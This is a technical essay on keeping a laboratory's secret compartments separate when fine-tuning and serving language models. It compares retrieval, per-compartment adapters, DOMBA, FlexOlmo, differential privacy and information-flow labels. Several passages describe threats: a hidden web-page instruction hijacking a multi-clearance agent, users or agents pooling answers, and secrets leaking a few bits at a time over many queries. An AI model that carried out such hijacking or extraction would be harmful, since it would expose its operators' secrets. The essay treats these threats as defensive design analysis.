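Retrieval more than doubled accuracy, while training on the text added only four to seven points. But the training was fairly weak, with rank-16 adapters that changed only two kinds of matrix, whereas AdapterSwap used rank 64 on all linear layers. The shared settings also cut every sequence at 300 tokens, although the text came in chunks of 1,000. If that limit applied here, training skipped more than half of the material.

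The last column overstates how well training teaches facts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, both from the same passages. The models trained on questions also chose answers through a classifier built for the test, while the others had to predict the right letter. On QASC, a set of school-level science questions, similar training raised accuracy from about 35% to 80% for the two models without instruction training. Much of this gain probably came from practice with the format. A laboratory could still copy the approach by having a model write thousands of questions about the laboratory's chip plans.

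Fleshman and Van Durme separated facts from skills more cleanly. They trained one adapter on each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, and others on five tasks such as fact checking and answering questions. The task adapters learned from examples based on other articles, so they contained little of the tested knowledge. The scores below are percentages of what Llama-3.2-3B achieved when it always had the right article and task adapters.

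| Source of facts | Without task adapters | With task adapters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5 | Not reported |
| Adapter trained on the article found | 62.6 | 92.2 |
| Text of the article found | 72.0 | 95.0 |

A keyword search chose the article in both lower rows. Without task adapters, reading the article helped four times as much as loading an adapter trained on it. Adding task adapters improved the retrieval system by 23 points. With task adapters, the difference between the two sources of facts was not statistically significant. The missing figure matters because task adapters alone might account for most of the 92.2.

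The best source of facts also depended on the task. Retrieval did better at filling in missing facts about a named person or thing, because the name leads to the right article. It did worse at identifying which person or thing a passage mentioned, because most words in the passage were irrelevant to the answer and skewed the search.

### Longer contexts and repeated searches

The objection about context length is much weaker than it was in 2024. Llama 2, one of the models in the AdapterSwap tests, could read 4,096 tokens at once, so 50 million tokens would have filled about 12,000 windows. Several leading models now accept a million tokens, so the same text would fill 50. A small compartment might fit entirely in one prompt, which would avoid the risk of a search missing something. Reading that much for every question is still slow and expensive, and *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026)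 notes that models can overlook or misread relevant passages in long contexts.

Agentic search, in which the model decides what to look for and searches repeatedly, probably matters more. Yang and colleagues' system searched once and read four chunks. An agent investigating a failed training run can find the run's codename in one document, search the logs for it and then open the configuration file. This addresses the complaint that a single search misses evidence scattered across documents, although each step takes time. So comparisons based on a single search probably understate what retrieval can now do.

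Every search by the agent needs its own permission check. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorisation at each step when a search follows links between records. If the system checked only the final document, a forbidden record could influence which permitted document the agent reached.

### Facts and practised skill

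For the laboratory, retrieval suits written information that users need exactly, such as a part number, a delivery date, an unreleased test score or the settings of an old run. These facts change often, and a partly correct part number from a model is worse than no answer.

The case for training is stronger for skills that no single document explains. A researcher who has seen hundreds of training runs may recognise from the first hours of a new one that it will fail. An agent can retrieve a few similar logs, but it may not learn the pattern from them. Some of this skill is general enough to train on unrestricted data, as Fleshman and Van Durme did with their task adapters. *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (2025) found that training can also improve how well a model uses the documents it retrieves.

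The difficult cases are secret skills, such as knowing how to tune the laboratory's own reinforcement learning methods. An adapter for that compartment may be worth the trouble, but tests on Wikipedia facts and science questions can't show whether it is. The laboratory could give the agent the same set of real research problems twice, once with search over the compartment's files and once with both search and an adapter, and keep the adapter only if it clearly helped.

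## Whether isolated training leaves each compartment with too little data

The drawback of training each compartment separately is that no model learns from all the data. A model might learn a great deal from ten compartments together but little from any one of them. Segal and colleagues give the example of a company that wants a model to write its emails. One department's emails may be too few to learn from.

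Experiments in the paper introducing DOMBA (short for double model balancing) suggest that the loss of quality can be large. The researchers fine-tuned an early GPT model on recipes from ten classes, such as pizza, and treated each class as a compartment. On new recipes, a model trained on all ten classes reached a perplexity of 15.6 (lower is better), while models trained on one class each averaged 27.9. On film reviews, with each film as a compartment, the figures were 41.6 and 54.2. DOMBA is designed to recover that quality while still protecting the secrets.

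### Two submodels that must agree

DOMBA divides the compartments into two halves and trains a submodel on each. To write an answer, the system combines the submodels' probabilities so that a token is likely only if both submodels assign it a high probability. Suppose the laboratory's chip plans are in one half. The new chip's codename is absent from the other half, so the submodel trained on that half gives it a tiny probability, which keeps the codename out of the answer. The laboratory's writing style and everyday vocabulary appear in both halves, so they can still appear in the answer.

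At this stage, even the chip designers can't get chip plans out of the model. The laboratory therefore copies the submodel that lacks the plans and fine-tunes the copy on them. For users with clearance for chip plans, the system pairs this copy with the submodel that already had them. Both have now learned the plans, but only one of the two has learned the contents of each other compartment.

### Token exposure

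Segal and colleagues measure how much a combined model leaks by comparing the probabilities that two models assign to the same token. A plain ratio of these probabilities can be misleading, as their example with a four-token vocabulary shows.

| | Token a | Tokens b, c and d (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in model 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability in model 2 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Plain ratio, model 1 to model 2 | 0.72 | 10 |
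| Exposure by model 1 over model 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| Exposure by model 2 over model 1 | 7.19 | 0.52 |

In model 2, a is 97 times more likely than any alternative, compared with seven times in model 1. It therefore makes more sense to treat a as a secret of model 2 than to treat b, c and d as secrets of model 1, which is how the plain ratios make them look. Segal and colleagues therefore divide each ratio by a typical ratio, the geometric mean of all four, which is $(0.72 \times 10 \times 10 \times 10)^{1/4} = 5.18$. The exposure of a by model 2 over model 1 is then $5.18 / 0.72 = 7.19$.

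An equivalent definition starts from the relative probability $r_M(t)$, which is the probability of token $t$ in model $M$ divided by the geometric mean of $M$'s probabilities for all tokens. The exposure of $t$ by one model over another is the ratio of their relative probabilities. DOMBA takes the smaller relative probability for each token,

$$m(t) = \min\bigl(r_1(t),\, r_2(t)\bigr),$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If GM stands for the geometric mean over the vocabulary, the combined model has relative probabilities $m(t)/\mathrm{GM}(m)$. Its exposure over either submodel $i$ is therefore

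$$\frac{m(t)}{r_i(t)} \cdot \frac{1}{\mathrm{GM}(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{GM}(m)} = \sqrt{E}, \qquad E = \mathrm{GM}\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)\right).$$

The inequality holds because the minimum is never larger than $r_i(t)$. $E$ measures how much the submodels disagree about a typical token. If they agree about most of the vocabulary, $E$ is close to 1, and even a secret token is hardly more exposed than in the submodel that never saw it. No other way of combining the submodels has a better worst case, because any model's relative probabilities have a geometric mean of 1. Their ratios to $m(t)$ therefore have a geometric mean of $\sqrt{E}$, and the ratio for at least one token must be at least $\sqrt{E}$.

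In the example, $\sqrt{E}$ is 1.64. The combined model assigns token a a probability of 0.82, and the token's exposure over model 1 falls from 7.19 to 1.64. If we took the minimum of the raw probabilities instead, the token's probability would be 0.96 and its exposure 5.6.

### What DOMBA recovered

The recipe data had 10,829 recipes in ten classes, and the film data had 22,742 reviews of 50 films. The base model, OpenAI's first GPT, has 117 million weights and was trained on books published by 2015, so it contained little information about the films. Distinctive ingredients and the names of cast members stood in for secrets. An attacker tried to distinguish these from substitutes by checking how much fine-tuning had raised the probability of each. An attacker guessing at random would score 0.5.

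| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, films | Attack score, recipes | Attack score, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A separate model for each compartment | 27.9 | 54.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SUBMIX, based on differential privacy | 25.4 | 48.5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

DOMBA closed about nine-tenths of the gap between separate and joint training. Segal and colleagues also planted a phrase of seven random words 30 times in each compartment. In the jointly trained film model, only about one in 270 million phrases of the same length was likelier than a planted phrase. With DOMBA, about 18% were, so the model had barely memorised the planted phrases.

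The comparison may understate how well separate training can work. Training used two passes over the data, and some films had fewer than 200 reviews, so the models for those films had very little training. Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter for ten passes.

DOMBA also gives up non-interference. Replacing the chip plans with recipes would change one submodel, and so slightly change the answers given to users not cleared to see the plans. The attack score of 0.62 on films shows that some information still leaks.

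### Small leaks across a long answer

The bound applies to each token separately, and exposures multiply over a sequence. The largest exposure that Segal and colleagues observed with DOMBA was 4.69. Ten tokens in a row at that level would multiply the relative probability of a secret phrase by about five million. In that worst case, the bound would offer little protection to a part number that an outsider could already narrow down to a million candidates.

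The same problem arises in research on copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023) had already proposed training two models on separate halves of the data and taking the minimum of their probabilities. Their bound covers whole outputs, but computing the combined model is impractical for long texts, so they suggested combining the two models token by token instead.

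Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, tested this on two models deliberately made to memorise abstracts of mathematics papers. In the worst 5% of cases, a token-by-token combination still copied an average of 342 characters in a row from one half of the data and 163 from the other. DOMBA would probably have copied less, because its minimum suppresses secrets more than the geometric mean used in this test. Abad and colleagues' own method, which tracks which model has dominated the text so far and gives more weight to the other, reduced the averages to 56 and 49 characters. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) also works over the whole sequence, by setting its leakage budget at that level.

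Repeated questions are a further problem. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that a model can satisfy the bound of Vyas and colleagues on every prompt and still reveal its training text a few bits at a time. Cohen constructed such a model for the proof, so ordinary training may not produce one. But an AI research agent can ask thousands of questions, and small leaks are more harmful to the laboratory than to a copyright holder. Vyas and colleagues point out that copyright protects a text's wording, not its ideas, and that a few leaked bits rarely infringe it. The laboratory has to keep the ideas in its chip plans secret, and a few bits could reveal the supplier.

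### Compartments that share secrets

DOMBA protects a secret only if one submodel was trained without it, so compartments that share secrets must be assigned to the same submodel. Segal and colleagues describe this as a graph with a line between any two compartments that share sensitive information. The graph must have at least two unconnected groups, and no group can be so large that one submodel is left with little data. They expect most organisations to meet this condition because an organisation's documents cover varied topics, but they did not test this expectation.

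The imaginary laboratory probably fails this test. The memo on training data connects data recipes to reinforcement learning methods, and the hardware budget connects reinforcement learning methods to chip plans. The lines pasted into a design note connect chip plans to serving software. Release dates probably appear in customer contracts, unreleased test results and plans for new architectures. A few more such documents would connect all ten compartments. However they were divided into halves, some secret would then appear in both.

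This would be worse than with separate adapters, where only people with clearance for serving software can get the pasted lines. If the lines are in both halves of DOMBA's training data, both submodels assign them a high probability and every user can get them. The laboratory could leave all the connecting documents out of training, but it would first have to find them.

### FlexOlmo

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed FlexOlmo to make separate training work better for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few experts for each token.

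Each data owner starts from the same public model and copies its feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately. The owner trains the copy, called an expert, on its own data alongside the frozen public original. This trains the expert to work with the public model and, through it, with experts it was not trained with. Without this step, the average score in one test fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

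Training the router normally requires data from everyone, but here the router is a table with one row of numbers for each expert, and each owner trains their own row along with their expert. The row starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents. The operator joins the experts by stacking their rows, and can also remove an expert and its row without further training.

The main comparison joined a public model with seven billion weights to experts in mathematics, code and educational text.

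| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics expert alone, the best single expert | 42.5 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation and half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, same data and twice the computation | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo kept about three-quarters of the gain from joint training on the same data, and slightly outperformed joint training that used the same amount of computation. With seven experts, it scored 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The paper reports an average improvement of 41%, but its average scores imply improvements of 30% and, with seven experts, 24%.

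This is good evidence that separate training does not have to reduce performance much, but it is of little use for judging small compartments, because each owner trained on 50 billion tokens, while one of the laboratory's compartments might hold a few million. The best scores also come from using all the experts at once, which only someone with every clearance could do.

*MetaMoE* (2026) points out that sharing a router row reveals the average embedding of the owner's private documents, so the gateway should withhold the row along with its expert. FlexOlmo's scores of 47.8 and 52.4 were measured after an optional step that tunes all the rows together on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. This step would let a compartment affect routing even for users barred from it. Skipping it lowered the score by only about one point in both tests.

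In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model only on mathematics, and its average score across all subjects fell from 31.3 to 25.8. Mixing general examples into the training data raised the average to 36.8 and the mathematics score from 33.6 to 41.9. A laboratory can likewise add public data to the training in every compartment without weakening the separation. Their full system scored 49.1, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything, but it trains the router on samples from every domain and averages some weights across experts, so the result doesn't show how much performance strict isolation would lose.

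### Differential privacy for a whole compartment

Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the effect of each record, also allows joint training on sensitive data. A training method $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies it if

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any set of possible models $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the record hardly matters, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, for instance, has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2.0 for each sequence of training text.

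Differential privacy for individual records works for a phone number that appears once, but a chip's codename might appear in hundreds of documents. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in the simplest analysis, protecting $k$ records together multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $k$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and 100 documents, the bound becomes $e^{200}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Tighter calculations give a smaller bound, but the protection still weakens as related records accumulate.

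The laboratory could instead make $D$ and $D'$ differ by a whole compartment. Chua and colleagues tried something similar on company emails, protecting all of each sender's messages together. GPT-2's perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection, 28.5 with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 and 35.2 with an $\varepsilon$ of 1. Each sender accounted for an average of only 13 of the collection's roughly 240,000 emails. Hiding a compartment that makes up a tenth of the data would take far more noise, and people with clearance for it would lose access to its contents too.

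### Stronger base models

The scarcity objection has probably weakened since these experiments, because much of what the separate models lacked was general knowledge. Segal and colleagues also tested the joint models on compartments that were not in their training data. The joint recipe model scored 19.9 on these, much better than the 27.9 that separate recipe models scored on the classes they had trained on. For films, the scores were 48.4 and 54.2. The test texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the separate models mainly needed more training on recipes and reviews of any kind. Current base models have already been trained on huge numbers of both.

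For a laboratory, the equivalent is how engineers write design notes or discuss a failed training run. A strong base model has already learned most of this, and the laboratory can add its house style and vocabulary by training the model on documents open to all staff. DOMBA would then add little and would still put secrets at risk.

Specialised data can still help when the base model is stronger. When Shi and colleagues started from a model trained on four trillion tokens instead of one trillion, adding experts in mathematics and code raised the average score from 43.1 to 52.8. A better base model can't supply secret knowledge that depends on several compartments, such as how a planned chip would change the best way to run the laboratory's reinforcement learning.

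The laboratory could measure how much the shortage of data still matters by repeating the comparison between separate and joint training with an old and a current base model, using documents written after both were trained. If joint training is barely more accurate with the current model, the adapters lose little by being trained separately. If a larger gap remains, the laboratory should check which questions the separate adapters get wrong. Those that need facts from two compartments require a user with both clearances, not more training data.

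## Users and agents with several clearances

A user with several clearances needs a model that can draw on several compartments at once. The laboratory's AI research agent needs this every day, because it plans reinforcement learning runs for chips whose details appear only in the chip plans. If the gateway loads one adapter at a time, even an agent cleared for all the compartments cannot draw on more than one at once.

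Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve a user with several clearances. The system can run the permitted adapters together and average their outputs, or merge their weights into one adapter beforehand. The laboratory can also train a new adapter on the combined data. All three methods respect the user's clearances as long as the gateway gives a combined adapter only to people cleared for every compartment in it.

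### Averaging, merging and joint training

With $k$ permitted adapters, averaging changes the output of each adapted matrix to

$$y = Wx + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta W_i\,x, \qquad \Delta W_i = \frac{\alpha}{r} B_i A_i.$$

This needs no preparation. The adapters stay in separate files, and the gateway can combine them for any clearance.

Merging combines the adapters in advance. The simplest merged adapter is the average of the updates $\Delta W_i$, which gives exactly the same output as the equation above because matrix multiplication is linear. However, the average of three rank-64 updates can have a rank of 192. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore merged adapters with singular value decomposition, which can compress the result by keeping only its strongest directions.

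The software has to average the products $B_iA_i$, not the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. As *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) points out, averaging the factors creates cross terms. For two adapters, the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\bigl(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\bigr),$$

so each adapter has half the intended strength, and the last two terms are updates that neither compartment's training produced.

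Joint training treats the permitted compartments as one. It can also use documents that belong to several compartments, such as the memo on training data for reinforcement learning, which neither single adapter may train on. The drawback is that the laboratory's ten compartments, which need only 10 single adapters, have $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ combinations, counting the single ones. Each compartment appears in 512 of them, since each of the other nine can be in or out. Training an adapter for every combination would take about 512 times as much computation as training the ten single adapters, and withdrawing one compartment would mean rebuilding or deleting 512 adapters.

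Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to use far fewer combinations. If the laboratory uses 30 clearances that cover an average of three compartments each, joint training takes about nine times as much compute as training the single adapters. That seems manageable for adapters this small.

### How much knowledge survives

The table gives the Utility Gap Index for word-for-word accuracy when users are cleared for two compartments. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

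| Dataset and model | Averaged | Merged | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA, Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| WMDP, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

With a single compartment, the largest gap on SimpleQA was about 0.50. Averaging two adapters therefore lost more than half the benefit, while joint training lost none. With more than two compartments, averaging failed catastrophically. Merging did better than averaging but got steadily worse as the number of adapters grew, and joint training still worked with more than four.

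The gaps are smaller because the answers are worse, not because of leaks. On SimpleQA, the simplest membership test still scored 0.95 to 0.97 for Llama with all three methods, so an auditor could easily tell which compartments were active.

AdapterSwap (Fleshman et al.) reports an even worse collapse from averaging adapters. Gemma-7B's perplexity on the second half of a page was 3.1 with the retriever's top adapter, 588 with the average of the top two, and 1,456 with the average of the top three. The other three models had perplexities of 1.9 to 4.2 with one adapter and 14 to 43 with three, even though the top three included the right adapter at least 93% of the time. For three of the four models, a user whose right adapter was averaged with two others got worse results than a user without access to it.

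Part of the problem is that adding the updates at full strength changes the model too much, while averaging them makes each compartment's update too weak. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that plain addition caused performance to collapse and that scaling the updates down recovered most of the loss. But scaling did not fully solve the problem. They trained one adapter on each of 15 recent research papers and merged only the adapters that a set of questions needed, using TIES, a method that prunes weight changes to reduce conflicts. Quality was best with one adapter and fell steadily as the number rose to five.

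In *Where Should a Document Live* (2026), Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues at Amazon trained a rank-64 adapter on each document in several collections, then merged the adapters for the documents that a search returned.

| Qwen3-8B | IBM technical support | Company earnings reports |
|---|---|---|
| No documents or adapters | 21.1% | 2.9% |
| One retrieved adapter | 57.4% | 34.5% |
| Three retrieved adapters, merged | 23.5% | 4.9% |
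| One adapter trained on the whole collection | 40.0% | 13.0% |

Merging three adapters erased nearly everything the model had learned from them. Larger adapters and more sophisticated merging methods made no significant difference. A compartment's adapter covers far more text than one document, so the laboratory's losses could differ, but these results give little reason to expect small ones. *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA* (2026) likewise found that merging five separately trained adapters did worse than training one adapter on all five domains.

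Attempts to improve the geometry of merging have not helped much either. *PermDoRA* averaged the directions of the updates separately from their sizes and got the same accuracy as plain averaging. But accuracy on SimpleQA was only about 0.5% for Llama and 1.2% for Mistral, too low to show whether the method helps. Some merges fail because the adapters themselves are faulty. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked public adapters offered for Llama-3.1-8B and found one that did almost nothing and another trained for the earlier Llama 3. A laboratory that trains its own adapters can rule out both faults.

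### Alternatives to averaging

LoRA-Augmented Generation, which Fleshman and Van Durme tested with 1,000 Wikipedia adapters, picks one knowledge adapter for each token at each layer instead of blending them. Beforehand, it rewrites each adapter's update so that the rows of a matrix $A^*$ are the input directions to which the adapter responds, scaled by the strength of the response. For an input $x$, it compares $x$ with each adapter's strongest direction, keeps the 20 best matches, and picks the one with the largest $\lVert A^*x \rVert$. With only ten compartments, the laboratory could skip the step that narrows the adapters to 20.

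This method reached 92.1% of the score achieved with the correct adapters, compared with 84.8% for a method that used only the strongest direction. As with SEQR, forbidden data can't affect the choice of adapter if the system considers only permitted adapters. One token can use the chip-plans adapter and the next can use the reinforcement learning adapter, and later tokens can draw on the results of both. Fleshman and Van Durme didn't test whether the model can combine knowledge this way, because their evaluation treated one article as the right source for each question. In Back and colleagues' tests, neither this method nor similar ones consistently matched perfect selection.

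The strongest results for combining sources come from methods that store knowledge outside the model's weights. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to process later tokens. A "cartridge" is a small cache that developers train to stand in for a document. The system places several cartridges one after another, like documents in a prompt, instead of adding their numbers together. When Rakotonirina and colleagues increased the number of retrieved cartridges from one to ten, accuracy on fictional patient records rose from 70.8% to 83.2%. Cartridges were the only method that matched putting the documents themselves in the prompt, though they made the model somewhat worse at other tasks, especially coding. Combining them also depends on a special mixed training method, and the laboratory would have to keep forbidden documents out of that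 mix.

Adapters can still help a model that reads documents. Back and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about long stories, where the answers depend on distant passages. The model scored 22.4 for overlap with the correct answers when it used three merged adapters, 33.8 with the full text in the prompt, and 38.8 with both. On another set of reading questions, adding the adapters to the full text lowered the score from 70.2% to 69.2%. For facts spread over several compartments, the laboratory should therefore start with a permission-filtered search and add a jointly trained adapter only if it helps.

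Two newer methods may make adapters easier to combine. *Palette* (2026) trains each adapter to have almost no effect outside its own subject, so that an operator can add several together. Its adapters relax refusals for authorised users, and these may be easier to add together than adapters that hold facts. *Latent Merger* (2026) starts from a network that turns documents into adapters, and trains a second network to combine the documents' internal representations before the first network produces an adapter. For either method, a laboratory would need to use public text for the shared part of the training, or one compartment's data could affect another's adapter.

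### Restrictions that combine

Adapters add knowledge for each clearance, whereas Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, start with a model that already has the knowledge and remove some of it for each user. They build on the least-privilege models of Rauba and colleagues, which weaken a matrix by dropping some of the terms that make it up. Each of 84 matrices in Qwen3-1.7B can be set separately to one of ten levels, which allows $10^{84}$ combinations. The gateway applies the combination assigned to the user.

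The settings form a lattice, an ordering in which any two settings have a meet and a join. One setting is below another if none of its dials is set higher than the other's. The meet takes the lower of the two levels on each dial, and the join takes the higher.

In a model with two dials that each go up to 10, the setting (4, 10) might suppress biology and (10, 3) might suppress chemistry. A user cleared for neither subject gets the meet, (4, 3). If a user barred only from biology and a user barred only from chemistry share their answers, the design treats them as holding the join, (10, 10), which is the full model.

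The researchers first trained the model to work with various dials turned down. They then searched for settings that lowered accuracy on one hazardous subject (biology, chemistry or computer security) while preserving accuracy on ordinary subjects and the fluency of the model's text. They used half of the test questions for the search and checked the results on the other half only once, after the search had finished.

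| Subject restricted | Accuracy removed, search half | Accuracy removed, held-out half | Full model's held-out accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 40.1 points |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Computer security | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 16.6 points |

At least half of the apparent suppression disappeared on the held-out questions, and the computer-security setting slightly improved accuracy. On a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the chemistry setting also raised accuracy in chemistry. Reporting only the search results would have greatly overstated the protection.

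Combining restrictions roughly preserved security. On held-out questions, the meet of the biology and chemistry settings removed 6.8 points in biology and 6.9 in chemistry, more than either setting alone removed from its own subject. In 35 of 180 held-out comparisons, the combination suppressed a subject less than the original setting did, compared with 102 on the search half. The proof that security composes assumes that turning a dial down never raises accuracy, but accuracy rose in 383 of the 2,016 single changes measured. Only one held-out effect of combining settings remained significant after statistical correction, and in that case combining them strengthened the restriction.

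Restrictions that did little harm separately did much more harm together. Suppose the model scores the right answer 1.0 higher than the best wrong answer, and each of two restrictions lowers that margin by 0.6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 0.4 and the model still answers correctly, but with both it is −0.2 and the model answers incorrectly. If every question were like this, neither restriction alone would reduce accuracy, but both together would reduce it to zero. On SmolLM2, no single restriction lowered accuracy in subjects such as philosophy and law by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered it by 17.1 points.

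The restrictions tested were too weak to protect a secret, and the method only suppresses what a model already knows rather than teaching it the contents of a compartment. Still, the experiment is a good reason to test every combination a laboratory uses, with questions that weren't used to design it.

### Users who pool their answers

Vanagas and colleagues also point out that a restriction that holds for each member of a group can fail for the group as a whole. Two users may both lack permission for biology but have different dials turned down to suppress it. The join of their settings could restore the model's knowledge of biology, so the provider has to test joins as well as individual settings. In Qwen3-1.7B, three of the four joins of the chosen settings were identical to the full model.

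The join only approximates what colluding users can do. They cannot run the model at the joint setting, but they can compare its answers and reason about them outside the model.

Separate adapters avoid part of this problem. If nobody in a group has clearance for chip plans, none of the adapters they can use contain those plans, provided that none leaked into the training data, so a thousand such users can extract no more about the plans than one could. But a chip designer can still pass an answer to a colleague who lacks clearance, just as they could pass on a document. The gateway can record who asked for what, but it can't stop people from sharing answers elsewhere.

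AI agents make pooling faster and harder to notice, because they can exchange thousands of messages an hour through shared files or code repositories. A laboratory should therefore check permissions on the channels between agents as well as on the model.

### An agent with three clearances

The laboratory's agent has clearance for data recipes, reinforcement learning methods and chip plans. One process with an adapter trained on all three could find, for example, that a planned chip has enough memory for a method the laboratory had rejected because it needed too much. But an attacker who takes control of that process through a hidden instruction in a web page can ask it about all three compartments. Anything the process writes may also draw on all three, which limits who should read it.

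The gateway could instead open a separate session for each task and grant only the compartments the task needs. A session that selects training texts could access data recipes, while one that schedules a run could access reinforcement learning methods and chip plans. An attacker who hijacked the first session would learn nothing about chips from it. Three compartments have only seven combinations, so the laboratory could train an adapter for each one.

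This works only if the sessions don't share an unrestricted memory. If the scheduling session saves the new chip's specifications in a notebook that every later session reads, even sessions without clearance for the chip will see them. Each note needs its own access check. Where possible, sessions should exchange short results in a fixed format, such as whether a run fits on the available hardware, instead of free text.

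Separate sessions should be the default, because most tasks probably don't need all three compartments. The drawback is that a session may give no sign that information it can't access would change its answer. The laboratory could run a joint session for planning decisions, with no internet access and a person checking what leaves it. The gateway or a member of staff should decide which compartments a task can access, since a hijacked agent would ask for all of them.

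### What a combination can reveal

A combined adapter can reveal facts that appear in neither compartment. For example, the chip plans might record how many chips the laboratory has ordered and how fast they are, while the reinforcement learning notes record how long the next run will last. Together, this is enough to work out the computing power for the run, which narrows down the size of the model. That size belongs to the architecture compartment, for which the agent has no clearance. The agent was cleared for every record used, so the system still meets both Jayaraman and colleagues' definition and non-interference.

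*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging adapters could bring back reasoning traces, the model's written working, because the adapters conflicted in the model's last layers. A trace might include a secret that the final answer would have left out. *Compress then Merge* (2026) reports that merging also makes behaviour harder to attribute to a particular data source, which complicates safety audits.

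An auditor therefore has to question the combined adapter even if each single adapter has passed. For the agent, the questions would include the planned model's size and other facts from compartments it isn't cleared for. If the combined adapter answers these correctly more often than the single adapters do, the laboratory can reserve it for people who also have the missing clearance, or remove the records that make the inference possible.

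## What label a model's answer should carry

Anything an agent writes is a new document, and someone has to decide who may read it. The cautious rule is to label it with every compartment that appears in any source that could have influenced it, which is called the join of the sources' labels. This is safe, but it can bar almost everyone in the laboratory from reading an ordinary message.

### Rules from military computing

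The rule goes back to research for the US Air Force in the 1970s. At the MITRE Corporation, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out to define precisely when a computer system is secure. Their work led to two rules:

- No reading up: a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's label.
- No writing down: a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's label.

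One label dominates another if its secrecy level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. In *enclawed*, Metere (2026) builds this comparison into gateway software for an AI assistant.

The first rule is ordinary access control. The second is needed because a program that has read a secret can copy it elsewhere, even if the person running it is honest. An AI agent might do this by mistake or because of an instruction hidden in a web page.

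Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that such labels form a lattice. In one of her examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and information that combines medical and financial data may flow only to files with both labels.

Denning also distinguished explicit flows from implicit ones. Copying a chip's delivery date into a ticket is an explicit flow. An implicit flow occurs if the laboratory's agent has instructions to open a ticket only when the delivery is late. A colleague who finds no ticket then learns that the chip is on time, although the agent wrote nothing. Bell and LaPadula's rules stop both kinds, because an agent that has read the chip plans can't write to the colleague's tracker at all.

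Those rules describe a mechanism, whereas *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined the result a mechanism should achieve. That result is non-interference, which Tiwari and colleagues later applied to training data. Under non-interference, an answer's label is high enough if changing data outside the label would not change the probability of any possible answer.

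### A two-line bug report

Suppose the agent is scheduling a reinforcement learning run on the new chips. It uses an adapter trained jointly on its three compartments: data recipes, reinforcement learning methods and chip plans. A logging script crashes, and the agent writes a bug report:

> The log script fails if a run's name contains a slash.
> Replace slashes before saving the file.

The cautious label for this report $y$ is

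$$\ell(y) = \ell(x) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{d \in R} \ell(d) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_{i \in A} \ell(D_i),$$

where $\sqcup$ is the join, $x$ is the prompt with the earlier conversation, $R$ is the set of documents and tool results the agent has read, $A$ is the set of adapters in use, and $D_i$ is the whole training set of adapter $i$. The adapter alone contributes all three compartments.

Nothing in the report is secret, but the engineer who maintains the script can't read the report because they are cleared only for serving software. The researcher who asked for the run can't read it either, because they lack clearance for chip plans. If another agent with all four clearances reads the report and repairs the script, the labels on the script and on every log it then writes grow to four compartments.

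The number of possible readers falls quickly as a document draws on more compartments. Suppose the laboratory has 500 staff, each compartment is open to 30% of them, and clearances are independent of each other. Then 150 people can read a document that draws on one compartment, 45 can read one that draws on two, about 14 can read one that draws on three, and about 4 can read one that draws on four. Real clearances overlap more than this, which would slow the fall but not stop it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use the established term "label creep" for this problem.

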